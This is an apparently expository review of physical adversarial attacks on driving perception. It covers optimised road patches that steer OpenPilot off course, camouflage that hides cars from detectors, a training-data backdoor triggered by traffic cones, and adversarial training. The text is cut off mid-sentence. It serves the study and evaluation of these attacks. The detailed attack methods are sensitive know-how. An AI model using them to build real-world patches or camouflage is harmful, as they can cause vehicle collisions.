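Designing the patch starts with a recording of one ordinary drive. The software converts each frame to a view from above, inserts the patch, and runs OpenPilot on the result. A simple model of the car's motion then predicts its new position, and the software shifts and rotates the next frame to match. After working through the recording, the software calculates which changes to the patch would bend the planned path further in the chosen direction. It averages these changes over all frames, updates the patch, and removes anything that no longer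 looks like dirt. It repeats this process until the simulated car has moved far enough.

The team optimises the bend in the path because the steering calculation isn't differentiable, so gradients can't pass through it. The attack is white-box, and the team tested each patch on the system they had made it for.

An attack succeeds if, within 2.5 seconds, the car deviates from its unattacked course by more than 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. A typical car leaves a typical American lane at these distances, and 2.5 seconds is a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. The definition does not include the number of lane points the network got wrong.

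For each of 40 short recordings, half from highways and half from local roads, the team made one patch to push the car left and one to push it right. The least visible patches succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 cases, and two versions that were easier to see succeeded in all of them. On average, the car crossed the threshold in about 0.9 seconds.

For comparison, the team optimised a patch for single frames from many angles, as earlier attacks on signs did. They also drew a plain white line across the same area, tried every position on a 20-centimetre grid and kept the best one. The table gives success rates in percent for patches of three lengths.

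| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty road patch | 66.25 | 82.50 | 100 |
| Patch optimised for single frames | 0 | 8.75 | 50.00 |
| Best white line | 2.50 | 13.75 | 53.75 |

Of the three, the white line most resembles the tyre marks and repair seams in LanEvil++. Even in the best position, it rarely worked when the area was short, while the optimised dirt worked in two cases out of three. At 36 metres, the line worked about half the time, so a long misleading mark can be dangerous without optimisation.

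The team also tried patches on three versions of OpenPilot's lane network with quite different designs. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time against the version they were made for, and 63% of the time on average against the other versions. The team couldn't test whether the patches would transfer to Tesla's or General Motors' systems, which aren't open source.

All of these results come from recordings with the patch inserted digitally. To test a printed patch, the team built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at it. OpenPilot's steering angle was 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° the software had predicted. Without the patch, it was 0.9° to the right. The effect persisted under 12 lighting levels and from 45 camera positions.

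In a driving simulator with a 70-metre-long patch, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The team also drove a real Toyota Camry on a dead-end road with cardboard boxes beside the lane. They fed OpenPilot false lane positions from the simulation instead of placing a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs. Its collision warning sounded in five of them, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic brakes never came on.

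Together, these tests cover every step from printed patch to collision, but no single test covers them all. The team never drove a real car over a full-size patch, partly because OpenPilot does not engage below 28 mph and they had no private test track.

### Patches made for four lane networks

The published results of the dirty road patch experiments didn't include detection accuracy. Sato and Chen later measured it by adapting the attack to four public networks of different designs. The networks describe lanes differently, so the researchers needed one optimisation target that worked for all four. They averaged the positions of all detected lines, weighted by the network's confidence in each, and optimised the patch to shift this average left or right.

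Each of 30 clips from TuSimple was attacked in both directions by digitally inserting a patch 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long. A new patch was made for each network, so these are adaptive attacks. The scores cover only the two lane lines on either side of the car.

| Network | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Drop | F1, clean (%) | F1, attacked (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
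| SCNN | 89 | 58 | 31 | 75 | 28 | 47 |
| UFLD | 87 | 36 | 51 | 77 | 8 | 69 |
| PolyLaneNet | 72 | 53 | 19 | 50 | 19 | 31 |
| LaneATT | 94 | 51 | 43 | 88 | 29 | 59 |

LanEvil++ also tested SCNN, UFLD and LaneATT, and its illusions lowered their accuracy by 4 to 5 points. The patches lowered it by roughly 8 to 11 times as much. Some of this difference must come from the size of the patch and from the networks' training, which used real highway images in the patch experiments and simulated ones in LanEvil++. But even the most severe illusions lowered accuracy by only 19 points on average, which is as much as the patches reduced it for the least affected network. The white-line comparison also suggests that optimising the patches matters a great deal.

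CLRerNet's 40-point drop in the three-task study looks similar to these, but it comes from the three-way steering task.

### Do accuracy and F1 predict steering error?

Sato and Chen mainly argue that accuracy and F1 are poor guides to how a car would drive. They say that nobody has justified the thresholds of 20 pixels and 85%, and that the metrics count all points equally, although those close to the car matter most for steering. The metrics also count all lane lines equally. Missing the left edge of the neighbouring lane does no harm, but if the network misses the left edge of its own lane, the car may mistake the neighbouring lane's line for its own and drift over.

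*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a forerunner of the paper, adds that a car can stay centred despite errors of more than 20 pixels, as long as the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. This is true if the errors on the two sides cancel out. If both lines shift to the right, the car will settle right of centre but won't keep drifting.

Sato and Chen therefore propose to measure the steering error itself. Their end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD) is the car's largest distance from the lane centre during a simulated drive:

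$$\text{E2E-LD}=\max_{t\le T_E}|L_t-C_t|.$$

$L_t$ is the car's sideways position at time $t$, $C_t$ is the position of the lane centre, and $T_E$ is one second, or 20 frames. The drive is a closed loop, meaning each steering decision changes the camera's next images.

Closed-loop simulation is too slow to use during training, so they also define a per-frame version, PSLD. It uses the network's output for a single frame, then lets the car steer by the true lane centre for the remaining steps:

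$$\text{PSLD}=\frac{1}{T_p}\max_{1\le t\le T_p}|\tilde L_t-C_t|.$$

Here $\tilde L_t$ is the simulated position and $T_p$ the number of steps, which they set to 10.

To compare the scores, they labelled the lane lines in 100 one-second clips from a public set of real drives and connected each network to OpenPilot's steering controller. Half of the attacks pushed the car left and half pushed it right.

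| Network | Accuracy, clean (%) | Deviation, clean (m) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | F1, attacked (%) | Deviation, attacked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 93 | 0.21 | 68 | 31 | 0.48 |
| UFLD | 92 | 0.18 | 60 | 21 | 0.58 |
| PolyLaneNet | 78 | 0.20 | 59 | 13 | 0.38 |
| LaneATT | 89 | 0.21 | 51 | 14 | 0.72 |

PolyLaneNet is the paper's best example of how a model can have lower accuracy or F1 without letting the car stray further from the lane centre. On clean images, it had the lowest accuracy but kept the car as close to the centre as the other models did. Under attack, it had the lowest F1 but the smallest deviation. LaneATT's F1 was almost the same, yet its car strayed nearly twice as far. PolyLaneNet describes each lane line as a smooth curve, which may be slightly off everywhere and still point in the right direction.

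Under attack, PolyLaneNet lost 19 points of accuracy, SCNN 25, UFLD 32 and LaneATT 38. Their deviations under attack follow the same order, as do their drops in F1. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but in this experiment the loss of accuracy was a better guide to steering than accuracy under attack.

PolyLaneNet's odd position is also partly due to the change of dataset. All four networks were trained on TuSimple, but the clips came from other roads and another camera. In an appendix, Sato and Chen trained the networks further on 100 more clips from the new source. PolyLaneNet's clean accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, and under attack it came second in both accuracy (62%) and deviation (0.54 metres). SCNN was first in both, at 67% and 0.52 metres. The appendix's table therefore contradicts the text, which still describes PolyLaneNet as the most robust network in these attacks.

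The broader argument rests on correlations. For each network, Sato and Chen checked whether clips with higher accuracy had larger or smaller deviations.

| Network | Accuracy and deviation, clean | Accuracy and deviation, attacked | PSLD and deviation, clean | PSLD and deviation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | −0.65 | −0.13 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| UFLD | −0.58 | −0.24 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| PolyLaneNet | −0.60 | −0.27 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
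| LaneATT | −0.57 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Deviation is an error in metres, so the negative correlations on clean images mean that the car stays closer to the centre when accuracy is higher, as it should if accuracy is a useful score. The paper wrongly interprets them as a warning that recent gains in accuracy may have made driving worse. On clean images, the average strength of the relationship is 0.60 for accuracy and 0.59 for PSLD, so accuracy did as well as its proposed replacement, except on SCNN, where PSLD was much better.

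The argument is stronger for attacked images, where accuracy correlates only weakly with deviation and the correlations for SCNN and LaneATT are not statistically significant. Squaring the strongest correlation shows that accuracy accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in deviation, and F1 accounts for at most 8%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which clips with a patch on the road would send the car furthest off course.

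Sato and Chen also tried other thresholds and report that they didn't help. But they looked for the settings with the highest correlation, even though a good score should correlate negatively with deviation. Their search therefore favours settings with little relationship to steering, and a better choice of thresholds might still work.

PSLD's correlations under attack, 0.93 to 0.97, probably overstate how well it predicts the car's deviation. To compute PSLD for a frame of an attacked drive, the researchers first simulate the drive up to that frame. The car has already drifted by then, so PSLD seems to include part of the deviation it is supposed to predict. This method also requires much of the simulation that PSLD was meant to avoid. PSLD still takes less computation than simulation on clean recordings, where the human driver's path supplies the starting position.

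### Lane networks in closed-loop driving

LanEvil++ reports accuracy and F1 and also tests whole driving systems. Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot to CARLA and chose eight scenes, two from each category. They ran each scene five times with a speed limit of 45 mph. Following the dirty road patch study, they counted an illusion as successful if it moved the car more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, although that study used the 0.285-metre threshold only for local roads.

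Road damage met this standard in 92.31% of frames, and in one scene tyre marks led the car into a wall. Yet road damage reduced accuracy the least of the four categories, by 2.6 points. This fits Sato and Chen's argument that a small loss of accuracy can hide a large steering error.

The result is less certain than it looks, because the two road-damage scenes may be unusually hard and OpenPilot's network wasn't among the seven in the accuracy test. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often OpenPilot strayed by 0.285 metres on the unaltered versions. In Sato and Chen's experiment, clean drives already deviated by about 0.2 metres in one second. Zhang and colleagues did report figures for LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, both with illusions (77.5%) and without (11.25%).

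The team also tested LaneATT on a small robot car, a JetBot, which drove four routes on a model road. It finished 32 of 40 baseline runs on the plain road without a collision, but only 9 of 40 when the team added shadows or road damage. This fall from 80% to 22.5% is far too large to be chance. However, the robot's steering was crude. It moved at 0.2 metres per second and chose left, right or straight every half second, depending on which part of the image contained the lane centre. A production car steers continuously and would probably recover from some of these errors.

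Detection errors can also have no effect on how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused a detector to fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. A lane-centring system has fewer such layers than a system that also tracks objects over time, which may be why lane attacks affect steering more easily.

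More recent work has moved beyond road patches. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks that use traffic cones, sun shadows, and false lanes projected by drones or shown on digital billboards. Its own attack targets a newer kind of network that builds a map of the road from camera images as the car drives. This attack makes inconspicuous changes at the roadside, not to the lane surface.

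*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a success rate of 57% with real traffic cones in 100 photographs from four closed roads, taken by day and by night. With simulated rain, blur or occlusion, the rate was still 45% to 49%. The attacker had tampered with LaneATT's training images to teach the network to misplace lanes when cones appeared. The 57% therefore measures how well a planted trigger works outdoors, and isn't comparable to the drops caused by patches and shadows that the other networks had not been trained on.

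## Vehicle detection under adversarial camouflage

Researchers design patterns that cover another car's body and can make a vehicle detector miss it. How well this camouflage works depends heavily on the detector and on whether the camera moves. In one benchmark, the same pattern cut the average precision (AP) of one detector by 92% and of another by 16%. In a different test, another pattern lowered a detector's AP to zero from one fixed camera position, but by only about 40 points when the camera moved.

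### How RAUCA optimises a pattern

Paint looks different from every angle and in every light, so a useful camouflage pattern has to work in thousands of images. CARLA can render those images but can't supply the gradients that show how to change the paint to lower the detector's confidence. *RAUCA* adds a neural renderer that supplies them.

CARLA renders an ordinary car from a known camera position, along with a mask that separates the car from the background. The neural renderer wraps the current pattern around a 3D model of the same car and draws the patterned car from the same position. It uses its own light source, so the drawn car lacks the scene's shadows and fog. To add them, another network uses CARLA's image to produce two maps that estimate how the light and weather changed the car's pixels. The software multiplies the drawn car by one map, adds the other, and pastes the result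 into the background. It then runs the detector on the image, calculates a loss, and passes gradients back through these steps to the pattern.

The loss depends on the predicted box that marks the car most convincingly:

$$H=IoU\times c_{class}\times c_{object},\qquad L=-\log(1-\max H).$$

IoU is the predicted box's overlap with the true box, $c_{class}$ is the detector's confidence that the object is a car, and $c_{object}$ is its confidence that the box contains any object. An IoU of 0.8 with both confidences at 0.9 gives $H=0.65$ and a loss of 1.04. If the pattern lowers both confidences to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.07. A second term with a very small weight penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pattern smooth.

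The team optimised the pattern against YOLOv3 on 40,960 images of one car model, an Audi E-Tron, in 16 weather conditions that combined four sun heights with four fog densities. The attack was much stronger with a more realistic renderer. With an older neural renderer, YOLOv3's AP on the camouflaged car was 60% after optimisation in one weather condition and 64% after optimisation in all 16, so the added conditions slightly weakened the attack. With the new renderer, AP was 42% and 30% respectively.

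In the extended version, Zhou and colleagues replaced 128 fixed viewpoints with a wider range of camera positions. They also changed the simulated paint to match the material of their physical camouflage.

### RAUCA on six detectors

RAUCA measures attack success by AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, where a lower score means a stronger attack. It tests six detectors on 7,593 images per pattern. All six were pretrained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so they had not seen the camouflage or CARLA's rendered images in training.

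| Detector | Plain car, AP (%) | Random pattern, AP (%) | RAUCA, AP (%) | Drop under RAUCA | Drop in new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (source model) | 70.0 | 62.3 | 30.4 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| YOLOX | 89.9 | 81.2 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 78.0 | 58.1 | 28.5 | 49.5 | 54.3 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 78.4 | 67.0 | 44.9 | 33.5 | 39.0 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 78.5 | 65.9 | 38.4 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
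| Faster R-CNN | 76.1 | 65.2 | 40.6 | 35.5 | 41.8 |

The pattern transferred well to the five detectors that the team had not used in the optimisation. They lost an average of 37.5 points, almost as much as YOLOv3, and two of them lost more than YOLOv3 did. However, the six detectors also lost 8 to 20 points with a random pattern, so part of each drop comes from unusual paint and would occur without optimisation.

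The last column covers 16 weather conditions not used to optimise the pattern. *RAUCA* describes the camouflage as more effective in these conditions than in the original weather. The drops in AP are larger, but mainly because the detectors found the plain car more easily. YOLOv3's AP on the plain car rose from 70.0% to 81.4%, and its AP on the camouflaged car also rose, from 30.4% to 36.9%. The original weather included darkness and dense fog, so the new conditions were probably milder. The test therefore doesn't show how well the pattern would work in harsher weather.

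The team also printed the camouflage, stuck it on a one-twelfth scale model car and took 552 photographs, some in fog from a smoke machine. YOLOv3's AP fell from 77.0% on the plain car to 19.5% on the camouflaged one. This 57.5-point drop is larger than in the simulator, probably because, as the team suggests, the photographs were taken from angles at which the attack works better.

### Hiding, inventing and misclassifying vehicles

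RAUCA's loss falls whether the detector misses the car or still draws a box around it but assigns the wrong class. *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second outcome, in which YOLOv3 labelled a plain car as a car with 87% confidence but the same car in FCA camouflage as a kite with 85% confidence.

An attack that hides cars turns true positives into false negatives, so recall falls in proportion to the number of hidden cars. Precision falls only because the existing false positives make up a larger share of the remaining detections.

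If an attack instead invents $g$ cars,

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+g}.$$

Recall doesn't change. The table shows each attack on a hypothetical test with 100 real cars. It also includes a case in which the attack moves boxes so far that they no longer match the cars.

| Attack | TP | FP | FN | Precision for "car" (%) | Recall for "car" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
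| None | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Hides 40 cars | 55 | 5 | 45 | 91.7 | 55.0 |
| Invents 40 cars | 95 | 45 | 5 | 67.9 | 95.0 |
| Changes the class of 40 cars | 55 | 5 | 45 | 91.7 | 55.0 |
| Misplaces 40 boxes | 55 | 45 | 45 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

Camouflage that makes a detector label a car as something else gives the same scores for the class "car" as camouflage that hides the car. The scores differ only in the class assigned instead, which gains 40 false positives. Most camouflage studies score only cars, so their scores don't distinguish a missed car from one labelled as a kite or a truck. The distinction matters for driving because a vehicle would probably still brake for a car labelled as a truck.

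The camouflage studies covered here measure how well a pattern hides or disguises real cars, so recall should fall much more than precision. This is why the low precision of YOLOv5-dt in the three-task study was hard to explain.

### Confidence thresholds and average precision

The confidence threshold also affects precision and recall, with or without an attack. Suppose a test contains four cars and the detector produces six boxes, two of them false. Suppose also that camouflage lowers the detector's confidence in the real cars but not in the false boxes.

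| Box | Confidence, plain cars | Confidence, camouflaged cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Car B | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Car C | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Billboard | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Car D | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Shadow | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The next table gives the scores at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Precision, plain (%) | Recall, plain (%) | Precision, camouflaged (%) | Recall, camouflaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
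| 0.8 | 100 | 50 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 100 | 67 | 100 |

On the plain cars, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 lets the detector find the two cars it had missed, but it also mistakes the billboard for a car. No single setting is correct, because a low threshold makes the car brake for things that aren't there and a high one makes it overlook real vehicles.

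AP doesn't require a confidence threshold because it uses only the order of the boxes, ranked by confidence. With plain cars, precision is 1 when the detector finds each of the first three cars and 4/5 when it finds the fourth, so AP is 0.95. Under attack the order is the same, so AP is still 0.95, even though a car whose software used a threshold of 0.5 would now miss every vehicle.

Average precision (AP) is useful for comparing detectors whose confidence scales differ, since a threshold of 0.5 may be stricter for one than for another. But it doesn't show how an attack affects a car that uses a fixed threshold, so researchers also need to report precision and recall at that threshold.

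### Forty-eight detectors in the same scenes

PADetBench tests how much the effect of camouflage depends on the detector. Lian and colleagues collected 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs, and ran more than 8,000 evaluations with 48 detectors. For each vehicle pattern they rendered 7,200 images in CARLA, covering three vehicles, ten weather conditions, and cameras at various heights, directions and distances. They also rendered the same scenes with plain vehicles and with random patterns, so that only the paint differs between the three versions.

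Camouflage reduced the detectors' average recall on vehicles by up to half, compared with less than a fifth for attacks on pedestrians. These seem to be relative losses, because the underlying graphs plot success rates. Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle attacks were more effective because their designers optimised them in three dimensions, while most pedestrian attacks use flat patches.

The AP scores below are for ACTIVE, a 2023 camouflage that repeats one square pattern over the whole car. Success is the relative loss of AP, calculated from the published scores.

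| Detector | Plain, AP (%) | Random pattern, AP (%) | ACTIVE, AP (%) | Success, random (%) | Success, ACTIVE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 14 | 16 |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 15 | 18 |
| CornerNet | 74.8 | 58.6 | 43.8 | 22 | 41 |
| VarifocalNet | 87.4 | 47.2 | 20.5 | 46 | 77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 51 | 82 |
| DETR | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 82 | 92 |

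The scores of YOLOv5 and VarifocalNet differ by 1.2 points on plain cars and by 54 points on cars with ACTIVE camouflage. CornerNet scores much lower than VarifocalNet on plain cars, but its score on camouflaged cars is more than twice VarifocalNet's.

Lian and colleagues conclude from results like these that a high clean score doesn't necessarily mean robustness. The published scores do show a correlation of about 0.6 between clean AP and AP under ACTIVE across the benchmark's 25 one-stage detectors, which predict boxes in a single pass. The correlation falls to about 0.3 without the five YOLO models, which do well on both, so clean AP is a weak guide to which of the other detectors will withstand the camouflage.

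Many of the attacks were also less effective in this benchmark than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the newer detectors and the harder conditions, and they tested the second explanation by removing rain, snow, fog, darkness and distant cameras. Without those conditions, ACTIVE lowered YOLOv7's score from 93% to 41%, almost exactly as its designers had reported. In the full benchmark, YOLOv7 still had an AP of 76.2% under ACTIVE.

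The explanation doesn't fit PVT, a transformer-based detector that scored 51% under ACTIVE in the easier test but 35.5% in the full benchmark, assuming both figures are AP. Harder conditions can evidently weaken the detector more than they weaken the camouflage.

### Is recall the better measure?

Lian and colleagues base their case for mean average recall on the error that an attacker wants to maximise. They define it as the share of real objects that the detector gets wrong, which gives

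$$\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{recall}.$$

The equation is correct, but its error rate is calculated only over real objects, so it excludes false reports by definition. That is mostly reasonable for camouflage, but it fails completely for an attack that makes the detector report nonexistent cars, because recall would stay the same however many it reported.

Another weakness of average recall is that it usually counts a matching box even when its confidence is so low that a car's software would discard it. The box only has to be among a fixed number of top boxes in the image. In a smaller PADetBench test that varied the camera's vertical angle, RetinaNet's recall stayed at 100% under every camouflage, although in the full benchmark ACTIVE cut its AP from 85.0% to 34.9%. The two tests used different images, but the contrast suggests that recall can miss a large loss of confidence.

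Lian and colleagues try to solve this problem by averaging scores over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which they describe as confidence thresholds. In most detection research, including *RAUCA*, the 0.5 is an IoU threshold. If their software also uses IoU thresholds, the average measures how accurately the detector places its boxes and does not address low confidence.

Their success rate, one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score, also needs a control. ACTIVE achieved 16% on YOLOv5, but the random pattern achieved 14%. With the random pattern's score as the baseline instead of the clean score, ACTIVE's success rate is 2% on YOLOv5 and 62% on Faster R-CNN. These rates are a better estimate of what the optimisation adds.

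### Smaller losses in the DCI benchmark

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) found much smaller effects in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection*. They introduced DCI, a set of CARLA scenes that includes seven traffic situations and a larger collection of random positions, and tested three detectors against three camouflages (FCA, ASA and DAS). The table gives the drops in AP, in percentage points, on the random positions.

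| Detector | Plain car, AP (%) | FCA | ASA | DAS | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 65.37 | 8.57 | 23.78 | 7.98 | 13.44 |
| YOLOv6 | 73.39 | 4.95 | 7.71 | 7.73 | 6.80 |
| Faster R-CNN | 56.81 | 9.60 | 12.05 | 6.32 | 9.32 |
| Average | | 7.71 | 14.51 | 7.34 | |

YOLOv6's average loss is 6.59% in the abstract and 6.79% in the text, but 6.80 when calculated from the scores. All three figures are percentage points. YOLOv6 lost about 9% of its clean AP.

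The averages combine scenes with very different results. At a roundabout at noon, DAS lowered YOLOv6's AP from 88.44% to 51.35%. In a scene where the car turned left, the camouflage usually made it easier to detect at noon. YOLOv3's AP there rose from 42.15% to between 55.76% and 69.58%, depending on the pattern. The formula would give DAS a success rate of −65%. A bright pattern may have stood out better against the road than the original paint, but the study doesn't test this. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues report the increase for a stationary scene instead, apparently because the scores in one table are shifted down a row.

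Both papers suggest, on weak evidence, that camouflage attacks may be approaching a limit. They base this on different patterns producing similar precision-recall curves. But Jiang and colleagues optimised each pattern in a single pass through the data with very small steps, so longer optimisation might have produced stronger attacks. RAUCA later lowered YOLOv3's AP by almost 40 points, compared with 14.5 for FCA in the same test.

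### The same paint from a moving camera

The camera's position may matter even more than the weather. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tested published camouflage patterns on an Audi E-Tron in a newer simulator, using DETR as the detector, which was not the source model for any of the patterns compared. The RAUCA pattern lowered AP from 100% to zero in all nine weather conditions when the camera was fixed and elevated, but lowered it much less from other positions at noon.

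| Camera | Plain car, AP (%) | Random pattern, AP (%) | RAUCA, AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, elevated | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fixed, in front | 100 | 96 | 20 |
| Flying over the car | 89 | 64 | 55 |
| Circling closely | 94 | 70 | 59 |
| Circling at a distance | 100 | 95 | 49 |

With a moving camera, average AP under RAUCA camouflage was 54%, and in two of the three cases AP was only 9 to 11 points lower than with the random pattern. The 46% average that Phute and colleagues report across trajectories also includes the fixed camera in front of the car.

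RAUCA lowered AP to zero in all nine kinds of weather, but from the same elevated position the random pattern also lowered it to 10% or less at dusk, at night, in medium and heavy rain, and in heavy fog. RAUCA's advantage was clearest at noon and in light or medium fog, where the random pattern had no effect. An older camouflage, CAMOU, was less effective than the random pattern on average, with a mean AP of 49% across the nine conditions, compared with 42%.

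The team also optimised a new pattern directly against DETR. Like RAUCA, it reduced AP to zero from the fixed position, but DETR still averaged an AP of 83% with a moving camera. RAUCA did better with the moving camera even though it was made for another detector, perhaps because its designers had optimised it over many more viewpoints.

Phute and colleagues found similar results in a broader experiment. They sampled 100 combinations of object, camera movement, weather, detector and optimisation method, and optimised a new pattern for each. They counted an attack as successful if AP fell below 50%. Attacks succeeded in 78% of cases with the elevated camera and in 20% with the camera flying over the object. Camera movement had a statistically significant effect, while weather and the choice among three detectors did not. Only eight of the scored combinations involved a car, and four of those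 attacks succeeded.

The team excluded 14 of the 100 combinations from these results because the detector missed the object even without an attack. A success rate that counts images with no detection would include all 14 as successful attacks, so Phute and colleagues report AP instead.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes camouflage made by editing photographs and meant to suit its surroundings. It reports that the patterns still work in other places of the same type. To test this, the researchers pasted two vehicles from each type of scene into five new backgrounds, some rainy or foggy. They did not change the vehicles' appearance to match, so the new weather did not affect how the paint looked.

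### How small losses fit with success rates above 90%

The three-task study reported a camouflage success rate of 97.48%, while the strongest attack in DCI lowered detectors' scores by an average of 14.51 points. These figures can be consistent because a success rate measures the drop relative to the starting score. In DCI's car park at noon, for example, ASA lowered YOLOv3's AP from 16.86% to 1.49%, which is a drop of 15 points and, by the formula in PADetBench, a success rate of 91%.

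The detector and the viewpoint can each make just as much difference. ACTIVE's success rate is 16% on YOLOv5 and 92% on DETR. RAUCA's success rate on DETR, with the same paint, is 100% from the fixed, elevated camera and about 42% across the three moving ones.

The threshold can make the two kinds of score differ even more. In the six-box example, an attacker who counts missed cars at a threshold of 0.5 would report complete success, even though a benchmark that uses AP would show no loss.

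An attack success rate above 90% usually shows that the attack can work under particular conditions. An average over many scenes better estimates how often it would work if the attacker couldn't choose the conditions. But an attacker can often choose some of them, for example by parking a camouflaged car where traffic always approaches from the same direction.

### From missed detections to driving

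None of these benchmarks connects the detector to a car's steering and brakes. Lian and colleagues cite *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, a 2023 paper by Wang, Luo and colleagues on how attacks that make objects disappear affect the whole driving system. Attacks can fool a detector without affecting the complete system, as in the experiment mentioned in the section on lanes, where the detector failed more than 70% of the time.

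Object tracking is one reason, because a tracker typically keeps a lost object for up to three seconds. At ten images per second, the detector would have to miss a tracked car 30 times in a row before the tracker dropped it. If it missed the car in 80% of images, independently each time, the chance of 30 consecutive misses would be

$$0.8^{30}=0.001.$$

The effect of camouflage depends on the viewpoint, so a detector's misses from one frame to the next aren't independent. A driver following another car sees it from almost the same angle for minutes at a time, which resembles the fixed camera more than the moving ones. Phute and colleagues used fixed cameras in front of the car and above it, so their results don't show how well RAUCA would work from directly behind. Tracking can't help if the detector never finds the car.

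Recall doesn't measure when the misses happen. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h for four seconds and the detector misses the vehicle in 20 of 40 images, so recall is 50%. If the misses are in every second image, a tracker can easily fill the gaps. If they are in the last 20, the car covers the final 28 metres without a new detection. Radar or another sensor might still find the vehicle, but a test of the camera network alone can't show that.

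Camouflage could also affect driving without causing missed detections. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes patterns that shift a vehicle's estimated 3D position over several consecutive images, which could make a driving system misjudge the vehicle's path. For a box 1.8 metres wide, a sideways shift of up to 0.6 metres leaves an IoU of at least 0.5, so the usual scoring rule would still count the detection as correct. The patterns transferred poorly, though. On a detector other than the source model, the largest shift in the final image was 0.13 metres.

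## Training against one attack and testing on another

Most of the networks described so far had no defence. The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial images with their correct labels. It protects mainly against alterations like those used in training, and it can make a network less accurate on ordinary images. In the three-task study, it raised one sign classifier's accuracy under attack by 13 points but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 21. LAMDA, the 2026 method that trains only on clean images, gained up to 12.5 points on shadowed German signs with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Its designers have not yet tested it against attacks aimed at the networks it protects.

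### What adversarial training optimises

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$, a measure of error, as small as possible. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version most researchers now use:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

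Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and $S$ the set of alterations the engineers have chosen to defend against. For each batch of images, the software searches $S$ for an alteration $\delta$ that damages the current network's performance, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). It then adjusts the weights to improve performance on the altered images. The new weights have new weaknesses, so the software repeats the attack for every batch. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

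The formula trains the network only on alterations in $S$. For pixel noise, $S$ is the set of changes of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. Shadows change pixels by far more, so training on noise does not include them.

Training against one attack can lower accuracy on clean images and still leave a network vulnerable to other attacks, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a classifier can tell two kinds of sign apart by fine texture, which is right for 99% of signs, or by the symbol, which is right for 90%. Faint noise reverses the texture cue, and a sticker reverses the symbol cue.

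| Training | Cue the network relies on | Clean (%) | Under noise (%) | Under stickers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Texture | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Against noise | Symbol | 90 | 90 | 10 |

Training against noise makes the network stop using its most accurate cue, which lowers its accuracy on clean images by 9 points. It also makes the network far more vulnerable to stickers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical argument for the drop in clean accuracy. Real networks combine many cues, so the changes are usually less extreme.

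### Adversarial training in the three-task study

MohajerAnsari and colleagues applied adversarial training to both of their sign classifiers. The table gives accuracies rounded to whole percentages.

| Network | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | Under attack, before (%) | Under attack, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls | 95 | 74 | 56 | 69 |
| ViT-small | 96 | 68 | 23 | 60 |

The gap between clean and attacked accuracy shrank from 39 points to 5 for YOLOv5-cls and from 73 to 8 for ViT-small, but much of the change comes from lower accuracy on clean images. For YOLOv5-cls, lower clean accuracy accounts for 21 points of the 34-point reduction.

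Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many signs are under attack. If that share is $p$, adversarial training raises the overall accuracy of YOLOv5-cls only when

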